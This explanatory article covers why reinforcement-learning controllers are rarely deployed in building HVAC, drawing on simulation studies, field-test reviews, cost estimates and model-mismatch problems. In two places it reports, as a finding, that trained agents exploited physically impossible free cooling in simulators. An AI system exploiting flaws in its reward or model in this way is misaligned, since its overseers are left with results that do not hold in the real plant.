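# Obstacles to deploying reinforcement learning in building HVAC and other safety-critical physical systems

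## What a reinforcement-learning controller does in a building

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment keeps the air in a building warm, cool, dry and fresh enough for the people or machines inside. A large building contains boilers, chillers, pumps, fans, dampers and valves, and a control system sets how hard each of them runs. In most buildings, that system consists of fixed rules and feedback loops. With reinforcement learning (RL), a program instead learns, from data or by trial, which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number that the designers define, here usually a penalty for energy use and discomfort. RL has run HVAC equipment well in about a decade of simulation studies, but very few real buildings use it. The reasons have as much to do with the equipment and the people around it as with the learning algorithm.

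### From a setpoint to a valve

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-storey teaching building in Burnaby, Canada, as its running example. The building has ten air-handling units. One of them mixes outdoor air with air returning from seven zones on the fourth floor, filters the mixture, passes it over a heating coil and a cooling coil, and blows it back to the zones. A boiler supplies hot water to the heating coil, and an electric valve controls the flow.

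Suppose the air leaving this unit should be at 18 °C instead of 16 °C. That target is a setpoint, and choosing setpoints and operating modes every few minutes or hours is called supervisory control. The new setpoint goes to the building management system (BMS), the software and network that read the building's sensors and command its equipment. The BMS passes it to the air-handling unit's own controller, which compares it with the temperature measured in the duct and opens the hot-water valve a little. More hot water flows, the air warms, and the valve settles at a new position.

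The comparison usually follows a proportional-integral (PI) law. The proportional part moves the valve in proportion to the error, the gap between setpoint and measurement. On its own it never quite arrives, because at zero error the valve would go back to its resting position. In a zone that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated, a 3 K drop in outdoor temperature left a purely proportional loop a third of a degree off target for good. The integral part adds up past error and keeps pushing until none remains. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for RL across many buildings, gives the law for a damper that admits cool air to a zone:

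opening = minimum + [K_p · e + K_i · ∫ e dt] × (maximum − minimum)

Here e is the zone temperature minus its setpoint, and K_p and K_i are gains, constants that a technician typically tunes by trial and error. (Engineers often say "PID loop", after a third, derivative term that HVAC practice mostly leaves out.) These loops are cheap and well understood, but they have faults. If a loop stays active while the plant is off at night, for example, the integral keeps growing, and an RL controller placed above the loop inherits this fault. In another simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, eight hours of this growth held the valve fully open after the morning restart, and the zone overshot its setpoint by more than 6 K.

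A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the controller's observations into actions. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four places where engineers can attach a policy to this chain. It can adjust the loop's gains while the loop still commands the valve, or it can replace the loop and command the valve directly. It can also work alongside a planning controller that computes a path for the loop to follow, or it can choose the setpoint.

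Published systems differ widely in what they control and how often they act. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, trained policies that act once an hour, for instance by setting the temperature of the chilled water that a simulated plant produces. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, used a controller in an occupied Indiana house to send the heat pump's thermostat a new setpoint every hour. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, work at a lower level of control. Every five minutes, their policy proposes a chilled-water valve position between 0 and 100%, which a PI loop now sets. So far it has run on hotel equipment only in shadow mode, in which the system logs the policy's proposals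 on live data without carrying them out.

What can go wrong depends heavily on where the policy connects to the control system. If a policy writes a bad setpoint, there is still a feedback loop beneath it, and the machine's own protective cut-outs beneath that. A policy that commands the valve directly has to do everything the loop did, including keeping the system stable.

### One heated room as a decision problem

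RL needs the task stated mathematically, usually as a Markov decision process. This consists of a state s that describes the current situation, an action a that the controller can take, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each possible next state s′, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count. A single heated room can illustrate how these fit together.

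The simplest useful model of the room treats it as one lump of material at one temperature, hence the name one-node model:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

T is the indoor temperature and T_out the outdoor temperature. C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the room by one degree. R is the thermal resistance of walls, windows and leaks. The larger R is, the less heat escapes for a given temperature difference. Q is the heat that enters from the heater, the sun, people and appliances. According to the equation, the room stores the heat that enters and does not leak out, and dT/dt is the rate at which its temperature changes as a result. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write heat from the sun, the occupants and the HVAC plant as separate terms. Mulayim and colleagues add a second resistance, between the air and the heavy parts of the house.

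Suppose, for illustration, that C is 0.5 kWh per degree and R is 20 degrees per kilowatt, with 0 °C outside and no heat from sun or people. Holding the room at 20 °C then takes 1 kW. If the room has cooled to 16 °C overnight and the heater can deliver 2 kW, solving the equation gives about 1.8 hours at full power to get back to 20 °C. For people arriving at eight, heating has to start soon after six.

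The state here is the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time of day. The action is the heater's power, or a setpoint for its thermostat. The equation supplies the transition from one state to the next, with some randomness from the weather. A typical reward is

r = −(w_E × energy cost + w_C × degrees outside the comfort band)

with the comfort term counted only while people are present. The weights w_E and w_C fix how much discomfort the designers will trade for a unit of cost.

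At six in the morning, heating costs money and improves nobody's comfort. The benefit arrives two hours later. For this reason RL does not maximise the next reward but the discounted return,

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

With a discount factor γ of 0, the best policy leaves the heater off until eight and the occupants are cold, while with γ near 1 it preheats. How much future rewards count also depends on the time step. Ali and colleagues set γ to 0.98 with five-minute steps, so a reward loses half its weight in a little under three hours. With hourly steps and the same γ, that would take almost a day and a half.

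The value of this foresight depends on whether the plant has storage. Zhao and colleagues computed near-optimal schedules for several small simulated plants and compared them with the best hand-written rule. In two plants without storage, the gap between the rule and the near-optimal schedule was 1.3% and 0.18% of the energy the plant used with a fixed setpoint, so RL could save little more than the rule already did. With a 400 m³ tank of chilled water and electricity prices that varied over the day, the gap was 11.1% of the cost of running the plant without the tank. These results come from single test weeks on small models, and the two low figures are about as large as the modelling error, but noise is unlikely to explain the contrast with the storage case.

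A Markov decision process assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. In a real room, the air temperature alone doesn't meet this assumption. Air at 16 °C responds to the heater quite differently after a sunny day, when the walls are warm, than after a week of frost, yet the thermometer reading is the same. Designers therefore add recent measurements, calendar information and forecasts to the state, but this is not always enough. When Zhao and colleagues had a policy pre-cool a simulated office before expensive hours, it saved 5.6% of the cost, while a simple hand-tuned rule saved 12.0%. One explanation they offer is that the policy could only partly observe the cooling stored in the building's mass.

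### Rules, planning and learning

The incumbent controller, the one already running the plant, is usually rule-based at the supervisory level. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a ventilation damper that is 45% open when carbon dioxide is at or below 750 parts per million, 70% open up to 900, and fully open above that. A margin of 100 parts per million when the level is falling keeps the damper from switching back and forth between positions. In the heated room, a rule might start the heater at six on weekdays. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do, but it will start the heater at six even on a mild morning.

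Model predictive control (MPC) instead uses a model of the building to plan ahead. At each step the controller measures the current state, takes a weather forecast, and searches for the sequence of actions that gives the lowest cost over a planning window within stated limits. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and makes a new plan, which lets it correct for a wrong forecast or a somewhat wrong model. In the Indiana house the window was 24 hours and the step was one hour. Somebody has to obtain the model and connect the planner to the building. *All you need to know about model predictive control for buildings* (Drgona, Arroyo and colleagues, 2020) lays out a workflow for that.

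Model-free RL does without a predictive model inside the controller. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if the controller takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracket is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the old estimate, and α sets the size of the correction. In the heated room, the method first learns that a warm room at eight has a high value. Over many simulated mornings, that value spreads back to heating at seven and then to heating at six, without the algorithm ever predicting a temperature. Because temperatures and valve positions vary continuously, current systems replace the table of Q values with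 neural networks. Zhao et al. and Ali et al. both use versions of soft actor-critic, in which one network estimates values and another outputs the action.

Model-based RL learns a model of the plant from data, then uses it to plan or to train a policy. This approach overlaps with MPC. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, treat MPC and RL as two approaches to the same Markov decision process, and note that many researchers count MPC with an online-learned model as model-based RL. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, fits both into one framework built on dynamic programming, the mathematics of multi-step decisions.

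The Indiana trial shows how similar RL and MPC controllers can be. Both controllers solved a 24-hour planning problem every hour using the same simple thermal model. For the one labelled MPC, engineers fitted the model's parameters to past data and then kept them fixed. The one labelled RL fitted its parameters by imitating recorded operation of the house, then adjusted them and its internal cost weights every midnight. A reported comparison of "RL" with "MPC" may therefore be comparing two ways of finding parameters.

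Learning can also be offline or online, in either case with or without a model. In offline RL, the program learns from recorded data and doesn't act on the plant while learning. This is safe, but the data cover only what the existing controller did, so they contain little information about other actions. In online learning, the program updates its policy or model while controlling the building. It can therefore adapt as the building changes, but its early mistakes affect the occupants. The Indiana controller started offline and continued online. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues updates its policy each night from recorded operation, but it runs only in shadow mode, so the commands in that record come from the existing controls.

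### Why the training ground is usually a simulator

Trial-and-error learning needs many trials, and buildings respond slowly. Zhao and colleagues trained their storage policy for 100,000 hourly steps, which would take more than eleven years in a real plant. Their training runs took between 9 and 25 minutes on a laptop. A simulator can also replay the same hot week under two different controllers, which no real building can do, and an early version of the policy can try switching off the heating in January without making anyone cold.

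Developers therefore usually train a policy in a physics program such as EnergyPlus, or in a smaller model fitted to the building's own data, and then move it to the real plant. Mulayim and colleagues point out that making a detailed simulator for every building brings back the engineering labour that RL was meant to avoid. A policy also learns whatever earns reward in the model, including ways to exploit the model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report that trained agents quickly exploited any physically impossible source of free cooling in their simulated plants. They caught these errors by checking, for every controller, how much of the cooling the building needed was not delivered.

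### What "safety-critical" covers

People use "safety-critical" for plants whose failures range from a complaint to a death, and HVAC covers a surprising amount of that range.

At the mild end is discomfort. The usual measure is the predicted percentage of dissatisfied (PPD), an estimate of the share of occupants who would find the thermal conditions uncomfortable. The ISO 7730 standard derives it from the predicted mean vote (PMV), a score from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot) that depends on air temperature, radiant temperature, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity:

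PPD = 100 − 95 · exp(−0.03353 · PMV⁴ − 0.2179 · PMV²)

The formula predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied even at a neutral score of zero, since some people are always unhappy, and about 10% at half a point either way. The MPC controller in the Indiana house was set to keep the average over time at or below 10%. During the month of RL control there, occupants reported discomfort three times, once in the initial adaptation phase and twice around the middle of the month.

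Damage to equipment costs more and takes longer to repair. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite premature burner failure in boilers that cycle too often, and repeated short starts wear out compressors in a similar way. Water that freezes in a pipe or coil can split it, causing a leak that shows when the ice thaws. Both kinds of damage can happen in an ordinary office, so a control policy that seems to risk only a cold meeting room may also risk a flood in freezing weather.

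In other buildings, HVAC protects equipment or health as well as comfort. Servers give off heat around the clock, and a densely packed server room that loses its cooling can overheat within minutes. A hospital keeps an isolation room at lower pressure than the corridor so that contaminated air stays inside. If a policy slowed the exhaust fan to save energy, patients next door could fall ill, and because the room would feel no different, nobody would complain in time to prevent this.

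Still, many building failures are recoverable because buildings change temperature slowly, which also makes them tedious to learn from. With the heating off and 0 °C outside, the invented room above loses about two degrees in the first hour, so an operator has time to notice and switch back to the old controls. A runaway chemical reaction may not leave that time. How much proof a controller needs before someone switches it on should depend on which of these harms it can cause.

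## How rarely such controllers are installed, and what an installation costs

Few building owners have yet had to decide whether an RL controller is proven enough to install. Wang and Hong (2020) reviewed 77 studies of RL for building controls and found that about 11% of them, or eight or nine, had applied it in a real building. This figure describes the field as of 2020.

### Counting the field tests

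Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) made a larger count in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, looking for every peer-reviewed test of either method on real HVAC equipment. Of 2,892 papers on MPC and RL for HVAC, 104 reported such a test. Of these, 90 tested MPC and 16 tested RL, including two that tested both. So roughly one RL paper in forty involves real equipment, against one MPC paper in twenty-five. Khabbazi and colleagues divided by every paper their keyword search found, a much larger pool than Wang and Hong's 77 reviewed studies, so the gap between their RL figure and Wang and Hong's 11% doesn't mean that field work has declined.

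The 104 papers describe 206 tests, 23 of which used RL. The earliest RL test took place in 2006 at the Energy Resource Station, a research facility in Iowa, and the next ones date from 2016. Although the review calls these field tests, 45 of the 206 ran in laboratories such as test chambers, mostly without occupants. Reporting was patchy enough that the reviewers had to ask authors for basic facts about 45 of the papers.

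There is even less evidence from homes. Mulayim and colleagues found four earlier studies of RL in residential buildings, totaling 43 days of testing. One test from 2025 lasted 30 days, and the others lasted three, five and five. Two of the four took place in the same demonstration building in Dübendorf, Switzerland, and a third in a test room in Leuven, Belgium. Only the fourth, in Knoxville, Tennessee, used a detached house.

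Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings*, found that AI-based products for building control are on the market. They also reviewed how thoroughly researchers had tested RL in practical deployments, how the studies kept adaptive controllers safe, and whether the solutions could spread to more buildings. They found a lack of long-term studies, and the existing studies tended to control only heating or only cooling, so the reliability of RL in a whole building remains uncertain. They found no systematic ethical analysis.

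Khabbazi and colleagues collected data on 206 tests of MPC and RL controllers. Only 20 tests covered both heating and cooling, and of the 198 tests with a known duration, 82 lasted less than a week. A week-long test in January can show that a controller runs a boiler sensibly, but not how it will run the chiller in July or what will happen when a sensor drifts over a year.

### What the tests saved

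Khabbazi and colleagues judge that 71% of the 104 papers used experimental protocols that may give unreliable estimates of how much such controllers save.

Energy savings are hard to measure, partly because nobody can run the old and new controllers in the same building at the same time. Most researchers alternate them and correct for the weather, while others simulate what the old controller would have done. Simulated comparisons gave average energy savings of 34% in homes and 23% in commercial buildings, against 23% and 17% for measured ones. Khabbazi and colleagues note that a building model's error is often about as large as the 10 to 20% that advanced control typically saves. Somebody also has to tune the model by hand, so a researcher eager for good results could unintentionally make the old controller look worse. There were too few simulated tests for a statistical comparison, so this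 bias is plausible but unproven.

The evidence on partial control is firmer. Reported energy savings were 27% in commercial tests that controlled only some rooms or floors and 13% in tests of whole buildings, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). The reviewers attribute the gap to heat moving through internal walls. If the controller lets one zone cool at night, the adjacent zone loses heat to it and needs more heating. A study that meters only the first zone misses that increase and overstates the savings.

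Short tests also overstate a controller's savings. In homes, tests of less than a week reported average energy savings of 57%, compared with 22% for longer tests, but the 57% average comes from only four tests. A new controller that lets a building cool down uses heat stored in its walls and floors. The old controller uses extra energy to replace that heat after the test, when researchers are no longer measuring.

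To summarise the savings, Khabbazi and colleagues weighted each test by its length:

average saving = Σ (saving_i × duration_i) / Σ duration_i

For example, if one test saves 50% over three days and another saves 10% over sixty, the plain average is 30%, but the average weighted by duration is about 12%. Of the tests, 54 were then removed for using simulated baselines, 70 for covering too small a space, 13 for being too short and 16 for incomplete reporting. Energy savings in the remaining 53 ranged from −0.4% to 60.4%. The weighted average cost saving was 16% in homes (12 tests) and 13% in commercial buildings (six tests).

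Those averages pool MPC and RL, but the residential average includes no RL because all three residential RL tests in the review lasted five days or less, short of the seven-day minimum. In commercial buildings, 20 of the 154 tests used RL before filtering. If the filters removed similar shares of MPC and RL tests, RL was also a minority of those that remained. People who quote 16% or 13% as the expected savings from RL are therefore mostly quoting results for MPC. The Indiana house adds one month of RL data, with energy savings of about a fifth and a wide margin of error.

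### The price of connecting a building

All 104 papers report some benefit, but only 13 give any information about the cost of deploying, running or maintaining the controller. Most of the detailed accounts concern MPC, though they are also useful for RL because both methods need sensors, data connections and somebody to commission the system.

Hardware is often a small part of the cost of an installation. Khabbazi and colleagues cite one commercial MPC project that spent $975 on the equipment needed for control and $7,330 on instruments to measure how well the control worked. Another study used a $50 kit of two smart wall sockets and two temperature sensors. In a Swiss office building, new room sensors, solar sensors and actuators for the blinds cost 3,000 to 6,000 francs, and weather forecasts cost 100 to 600 francs a year.

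Labour costs far more. A team led by David Blum estimated 239 person-days for an MPC installation in an office building. Preparation took 70, developing and integrating the model 79, and the controller software 30. The remaining 60 went on commissioning, connecting to the BMS and maintenance. For smaller jobs, reported figures range from three days of staff time at most, including IT department approvals, to a week of installing hardware. According to a 2022 test in a Swiss apartment, one of the few RL studies among the 13, engineers must keep checking and adjusting the controller after it goes live (continuous commissioning).

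The most detailed accounting of labor for RL comes from the Indiana house, where the MPC controller took about 190 student-days. Around 150 of these went to work that nobody would have to repeat, such as setting up a cloud database, the software architecture and the sensing system. The other 40 were specific to the house: about 20 for fitting models of the building and its equipment, 10 for tuning and 10 for maintenance.

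The RL controller took about 45 student-days and the MPC controller about 190, but 150 of the MPC days went into work that both projects used. The RL project started later and reused the MPC project's database, software and sensors, as well as knowledge such as the curve that relates the heat pump's efficiency to outdoor temperature. Excluding the shared work, RL took 45 days and MPC took 40. Even that comparison is rough, because the 45 days include heavy modification of an existing algorithm, Gnu-RL, that had proved unworkable in the house. In both cases, the work was done by a third-year doctoral student who had other projects and was deploying an advanced controller for the first time.

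Failures in outside software connections or the measurement system also interrupted the RL controller five times, for about seven days in total, and each repair took a student between half a day and two days. A controller with a fixed model can resume after such a fault, but one that learns online may have recorded a command that never reached the heat pump. Unless somebody removes that data, the controller will learn a false link between the command and the temperatures that followed.

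Mulayim and colleagues then estimated what each controller would need in another house, now that both exist:

| Task | MPC, engineer-days | RL, engineer-days |
|---|---|---|
| Installing sensors and connecting the thermostat | 4 | 4 |
| Choosing the structure of the thermal model | 1 | 1 |
| Preparing data, fitting and tuning | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 6 |

The team calls the estimate speculative, and some details support that caution. The one day for fitting and tuning the RL controller is based on experience with a simulated building. Better software could reduce the MPC figure. The team later reused its MPC code for cooling in the same house in two days, although the resulting model was too inaccurate to deliver the earlier savings. Neither total includes maintenance or the work of recording the house's past operation, which the team assumes has already been done.

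One engineer-day in the United States can cost more than $1,000 with overheads, which according to Mulayim and colleagues equals several years of energy savings in a typical home. Suppose a household spends $1,500 a year on heating and cooling and a controller saves 16% of it, or $240. At $1,000 a day, the nine days of labour for MPC would take more than 37 years to pay back, and the six days for RL would take 25. RL's advantage in this estimate is too small to change the decision, because even an RL algorithm that configured itself instantly and perfectly would leave four days of work on sensors and connections, which is almost 17 years of savings.

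An installation can make financial sense for a campus but not for a bungalow, because the same percentage saving is worth more on a larger energy bill. If an office spends $200,000 a year on HVAC energy and saves 13%, it gains $26,000 a year. At the same day rate, the 239 days of Blum's project would pay back in about nine years. If a later installation could reuse the preparation and the controller software, and repeat only the modelling and deployment, the payback time would fall to a little over five years. A hospital or campus with a bill several times larger might recover the money within a year or two. The energy bills in these examples are invented, and the estimates leave out upkeep in later years.

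Khabbazi and colleagues conclude that researchers should now work almost exclusively on lowering the costs that recur with each new building. For homes, Mulayim and colleagues set a target of close to zero for these costs.

### A simulator for every building

RL attracted researchers partly as a way to avoid this expense. *Grid-Interactive Multi-Zone Building Control Using Reinforcement Learning with Global-Local Policy Search* (2020) notes that owners lose interest in optimal control because of its high costs. It presents RL as an alternative to MPC because a policy can be trained in advance and needs very little computing once it runs. With a model-free method, engineers would also not have to model the building's behavior.

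Although the finished policy contains no explicit model of the building, in practice it tends to be trained in a simulator, which requires one. If the simulator is a detailed physics program, someone must enter the building's geometry, materials, equipment and schedules, then adjust the uncertain values until the simulated temperatures match the recorded ones, before training can start. Engineers need another model for the next building because its walls, equipment and occupants are different.

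Nearly all RL controllers tested in the field were first trained in a simulator. Khabbazi and colleagues report this for every RL field paper in their review, but the comparison table compiled by Mulayim and colleagues includes an exception, a 2016 test in Leuven in which the controller learned from 15 days of direct interaction with the room. That controller only had to switch an air-conditioning unit on and off. The Knoxville controller trained on a simple network of thermal resistances and capacities, the same type of model that MPC would have used for planning. In a case like this, RL still requires the modelling work and adds a training stage.

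Neural networks were the most common simulators in the field papers. They learn the building's behaviour from its records, so the engineer doesn't have to describe every wall. But records from a building that has held 21 °C for three years give them little to learn from. A 2021 survey, *Data-driven Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Building Energy Management*, calls the dependence on accurate simulators and large amounts of training data the foremost challenge for RL in this field. Kannari and colleagues suggest using digital twins, which are models kept up to date with live data from the building, for both training and online operation. This could help where an owner already maintains a twin for other reasons, but other owners would have to pay for an additional model.

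Some developers have avoided the cost of building a simulator. In the Indiana house, the RL controller began by imitating recorded operation, though an engineer still had to choose the form of its thermal model. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a company-run project whose controller learned directly from real cooling plants. Its developers found it very difficult to tell whether a new version of the model was an improvement, because they had no simulator to test it in and little data to judge it by.

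Another possible saving is to train a controller once and reuse it in other buildings. Wang and Hong listed three barriers to adoption: slow, data-hungry training, insufficient security and robustness, and poor generalisation. They proposed transfer learning, in which a controller starts from what it learned elsewhere. Foobot, which sells AI-based HVAC control, acknowledges on its blog that existing techniques don't transfer easily and that adapting one to a new building takes significant engineering.

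### Nine challenges, and who has to solve them

RL has also been slow to move from simulation to real use outside buildings. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, of Google Brain and DeepMind, listed nine challenges that recur in physical plants, software systems and services that interact with people. *Real-world challenges for multi-agent reinforcement learning in grid-interactive buildings* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2021) adapts the list to buildings that adjust their electricity use to help the power grid.

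Neither paper classifies its challenges as technical or organisational, so the last column below is a judgement about who could remove each obstacle, either an engineer with a better method or the people who own, run and occupy the building.

| Challenge | What it means in a building | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Learning offline from fixed logs | The records come from a rule-based controller that was never optimal | Technical |
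| Learning on the real system from few samples | The controller must become useful within weeks of data, and behave acceptably meanwhile | Technical |
| Many continuous measurements and actions | Each extra zone or building adds more of both | Technical |
| Constraints that must rarely or never break | Comfort, operating temperatures, minimum battery charge | Both |
| Partial observation and change over time | Noisy or missing sensor data, new windows, different occupants | Technical |
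| Unclear or competing objectives | Whole-building energy against the needs of single zones or machines | Both |
| Explainable policies | A building manager must understand why the controller acted | Organisational |
| Decisions in real time | Computing in the cloud adds delay, and the connection can fail | Technical |
| Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | Heavy walls respond hours after the heating starts | Technical |

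Six of the nine are mainly technical, as one would expect from a list by machine-learning researchers. The two marked "both" also require people to make decisions before engineers can design algorithms. An engineer can write code that respects a temperature limit, but someone has to set the limit, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues remark that operators often assume safety constraints without specifying them. Someone also has to set the objectives, such as how much discomfort a tenant should accept for a lower bill, because no training method can determine them.

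In the original list, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed figures that help people interpret a controller's results. For buildings, Nweye and colleagues instead want actions that can be explained simply to a manager. They would favour an algorithm that performs somewhat worse if it is easier to explain, because managers are more likely to accept it. This is a substantial concession because research papers rank controllers by energy and comfort, so an easily explained controller that saves a little less energy would look like a poor result.

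Even the technical challenges can have an organisational gate in front of them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that the performance of the very first policy often determines whether the owners grant access at all. They define a measure for it:

J_start = R(Train(D))

D is the data recorded under the existing controller, Train is the learning algorithm, and R is the total reward that the resulting policy earns. A second measure is the smallest amount of data needed for the policy to exceed a required level of performance. An algorithm that becomes excellent only after two years scores badly on both measures, and an owner may stop using it after a poor first week.

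Nweye and colleagues tested the offline challenge in CityLearn, a simulation environment for groups of buildings. RL controllers decided when to store and release chilled water, hot water and electricity in an office, a restaurant, two retail buildings and five apartment blocks. Before taking over, they learned from a rule-based controller for periods of varying length. Learning for longer improved long-run results if the rules were well optimised, but risked worsening them if the rules were simplified. An owner with crude controls has the most to gain from a replacement but the least useful records to train it on. The experiment did not test for discomfort, since CityLearn meets every building's heating and cooling demand whatever the learned controller does.

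Neither list includes the price of installation, or the days of work on sensors and network access that make up most of the Indiana estimate for RL. A controller could therefore meet all nine challenges and still be too expensive to install in a house.

### Why there are so few

Technical failure would be the simplest explanation for why so few of these controllers are installed, but published tests give it only limited support, because most report savings. However, researchers rarely write papers about controllers they gave up on during commissioning, so the published successes are weak evidence that failures are uncommon. The tests are also too short to show how many controllers would still work well after a year.

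Khabbazi and colleagues report that neither RL nor MPC has been widely adopted in the industry, even though MPC doesn't need to experiment on the building, handles stated limits directly, and research on it took off around 2010, about a decade before research on RL. RL's own weaknesses are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Something both methods share must account for much of the problem, and the obvious candidate is the cost of connecting and maintaining each building. RL's particular weaknesses may explain why it has fewer field tests than MPC, although its later start would explain some of that too.

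At today's labour costs, poor returns are probably enough to explain why so few single homes have such controllers. This explanation is much less certain for large commercial buildings, because the few reported costs vary widely. Khabbazi and colleagues cite an MPC project that recovered the cost of its infrastructure in 13 heating months. They also cite a warning from the team behind the Swiss office test that engineering costs could exceed the savings unless modelling became more automated. Thirteen papers, most of them about MPC, can't show which experience is typical.

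Some RL controllers may also be running in buildings without appearing in any of these counts. Khabbazi and colleagues left out white papers, technical reports and theses, and companies that sell control software have little reason to report their installations in journals. Kannari and colleagues found AI-based products on sale, which makes such unreported use likely, though a product sold as AI need not use RL. The 16 papers cover only published experiments, so the number of working installations could be considerably higher. A vendor can spread its software costs over many similar customers, which a university team with one building cannot do, so researchers may know least about the cheapest installations.

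## When the training model differs from the building

A policy trained in a simulator can choose poor actions in a real building because the building responds differently from the simulator. This difference is called model mismatch. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since nobody can measure every wall and window. It tends to do little harm when the task is to hold a temperature, and more when the task is to plan ahead. Faults in the connection between the controller and the building, such as a thermostat that rejects a command or a sensor in the wrong place, are a separate problem.

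### Four sources of mismatch

The simplest source of mismatch is a wrong parameter. The model's equations are right, but the building's walls lose more heat than expected from the drawings, or its concrete stores more. Better measurements can fix this because the parameter has a correct value.

Missing physics is harder to fix, because no parameter value is correct when the equations leave out a process. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean et al., 2024) describes a simulator, developed by Google Research with several universities, that did not include heat radiation. When the team tuned it to match measured temperatures, the best fit had an implausibly high convection coefficient, the number that sets how fast moving air carries heat away from the outside walls. The team thinks the high value made up for the missing radiation. That value may work for the July days used in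 the tuning but fail in January, when sun and wind are different.

An accurate model can also become wrong as the plant changes. In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024), an operational change in a Swiss office's cooling system lowered the supply water from 19 °C to 18 °C. The available cooling power rose from about 600 W to 750 W, and the team trained a new policy. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual changes, such as machines losing efficiency, and abrupt ones, such as a new component or electricity tariff. Any of these may require engineers to adapt the simulator, retrain the policy and retune the learning algorithm.

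Finally, the training data may lack some of the states that the policy will reach. A model can accurately fit ten thousand recorded hours and still be badly wrong about an August afternoon with the fan at 5% if the data include no such afternoon. This matters more for RL than for ordinary forecasting because a new policy is meant to act differently from the existing controller. Training also steers the policy towards any state where the model underestimates energy use, as Zhao and colleagues saw when their agents exploited impossible free cooling.

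These sources are hard to tell apart in practice. When Lademann and colleagues calibrated their simulator against plant data, several parameters ended up at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed. They interpret this as a sign of remaining mismatch or measurement errors, but they can't tell which from the calibration.

### Why a steady building reveals little

Engineers usually get a model's parameters from the building's own records. Those records come from a control system whose job is to keep the temperature from changing, which makes them poor evidence about how it changes. The one-node room model shows why:

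C dT/dt = K (T_out − T) + Q + G

C, T and T_out mean the same as before. K is the heat loss in kilowatts per degree of difference, the inverse of the thermal resistance R. Q is now the heater's output alone, and G is the heat from sun, people and appliances, which hardly any building meters in full. If the incumbent controller holds the room at 20 °C all winter, dT/dt is zero and the equation becomes

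Q = K (20 − T_out) − G

The heat capacity C has dropped out of the equation, so three years of these records contain no information about how quickly the room warms or cools, which a policy needs in order to preheat it. The heat loss K still appears as the slope of heating power against outdoor temperature, but the solar gain G also affects that slope. The sun is often stronger on mild days, so the heater runs less both because it is warmer outside and because the sun heats the room. An engineer who leaves out the sun will attribute the whole difference to the walls and overestimate K.

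*Regression Models for Output Prediction of Thermal Dynamics in Buildings* (2016) defines data as informative if any two different models would give different predictions from them. Data from the steady room fail this test, because a room with a heat capacity of 2 kWh per degree and one with 10 kWh per degree would produce identical records. Control engineers call an input persistently exciting when it varies enough to tell the candidate models apart.

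One remedy is to disturb the building on purpose. Hu, Oldewurtel and colleagues (2016), in *Building Model Identification during Regular Operation*, did this on the fourth floor of an office and teaching building at Berkeley, which they divided into six zones. On weekends, starting at eight in the morning, they sent the maximum airflow to one zone, the minimum to its neighbours and a random amount to the rest. After two hours they moved on to the next zone. The contrast between neighbours was important because no heat flows between adjacent rooms that always have the same temperature, so the data can't show how well the wall between them insulates.

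The team estimated 13 parameters from two such weekends. The model reproduced zone temperatures on an autumn weekend with a typical error of 0.41 °C. They chose weekends because few people were there to add heat and the building's managers allowed uncomfortable temperatures then. An apartment block or hospital has no such empty days. *Self-Excitation* (2015), which proposes a controller that generates its own test signals, acknowledges that heating a building to learn about it uses energy, may disturb the occupants and can wear out or damage equipment.

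Even a well-identified model lacks information about who will be in the building tomorrow. In Hu and colleagues' study, heat from people and equipment raised zone temperatures on weekdays by up to about 1 °C. The amount varied from week to week, and the model's error grew the further ahead it predicted. The team improved its predictions considerably with a simple correction. Every 15 minutes, they compared the predicted temperature with the measured one, attributed the difference to people and equipment, and assumed that this extra heat would continue for the next step. That assumption is good for the next step because a full meeting room seldom empties within 15 minutes, but the correction can't predict tomorrow afternoon's occupancy.

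### How feedback records suggest a false cause

Records from a building under feedback control have another fault, which more data of the same kind will not cure. Suppose a loop opens a room's cooling valve by 50% for every degree above 24 °C. With u as the opening, from 0 to 1, the rule is

u = 0.5 (T − 24), which is the same as T = 24 + 2u

If we ignore delays, every record made while the valve is partly open lies on this line, regardless of sunlight or what the occupants do. An analyst who fits temperature against valve position will find that the room is 2 °C hotter with the valve fully open than with it shut. The fitted slope of 2 is the inverse of the controller's gain of 0.5, so it provides no information about the building.

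If a program treats this line as the effect of the valve, it reverses cause and effect. The valve opened because of the heat, but the model predicts that opening the valve heats the room. A policy trained in this model would keep the cooling shut during a heat wave and earn reward both for using less energy and for the cooler room that the model predicts.

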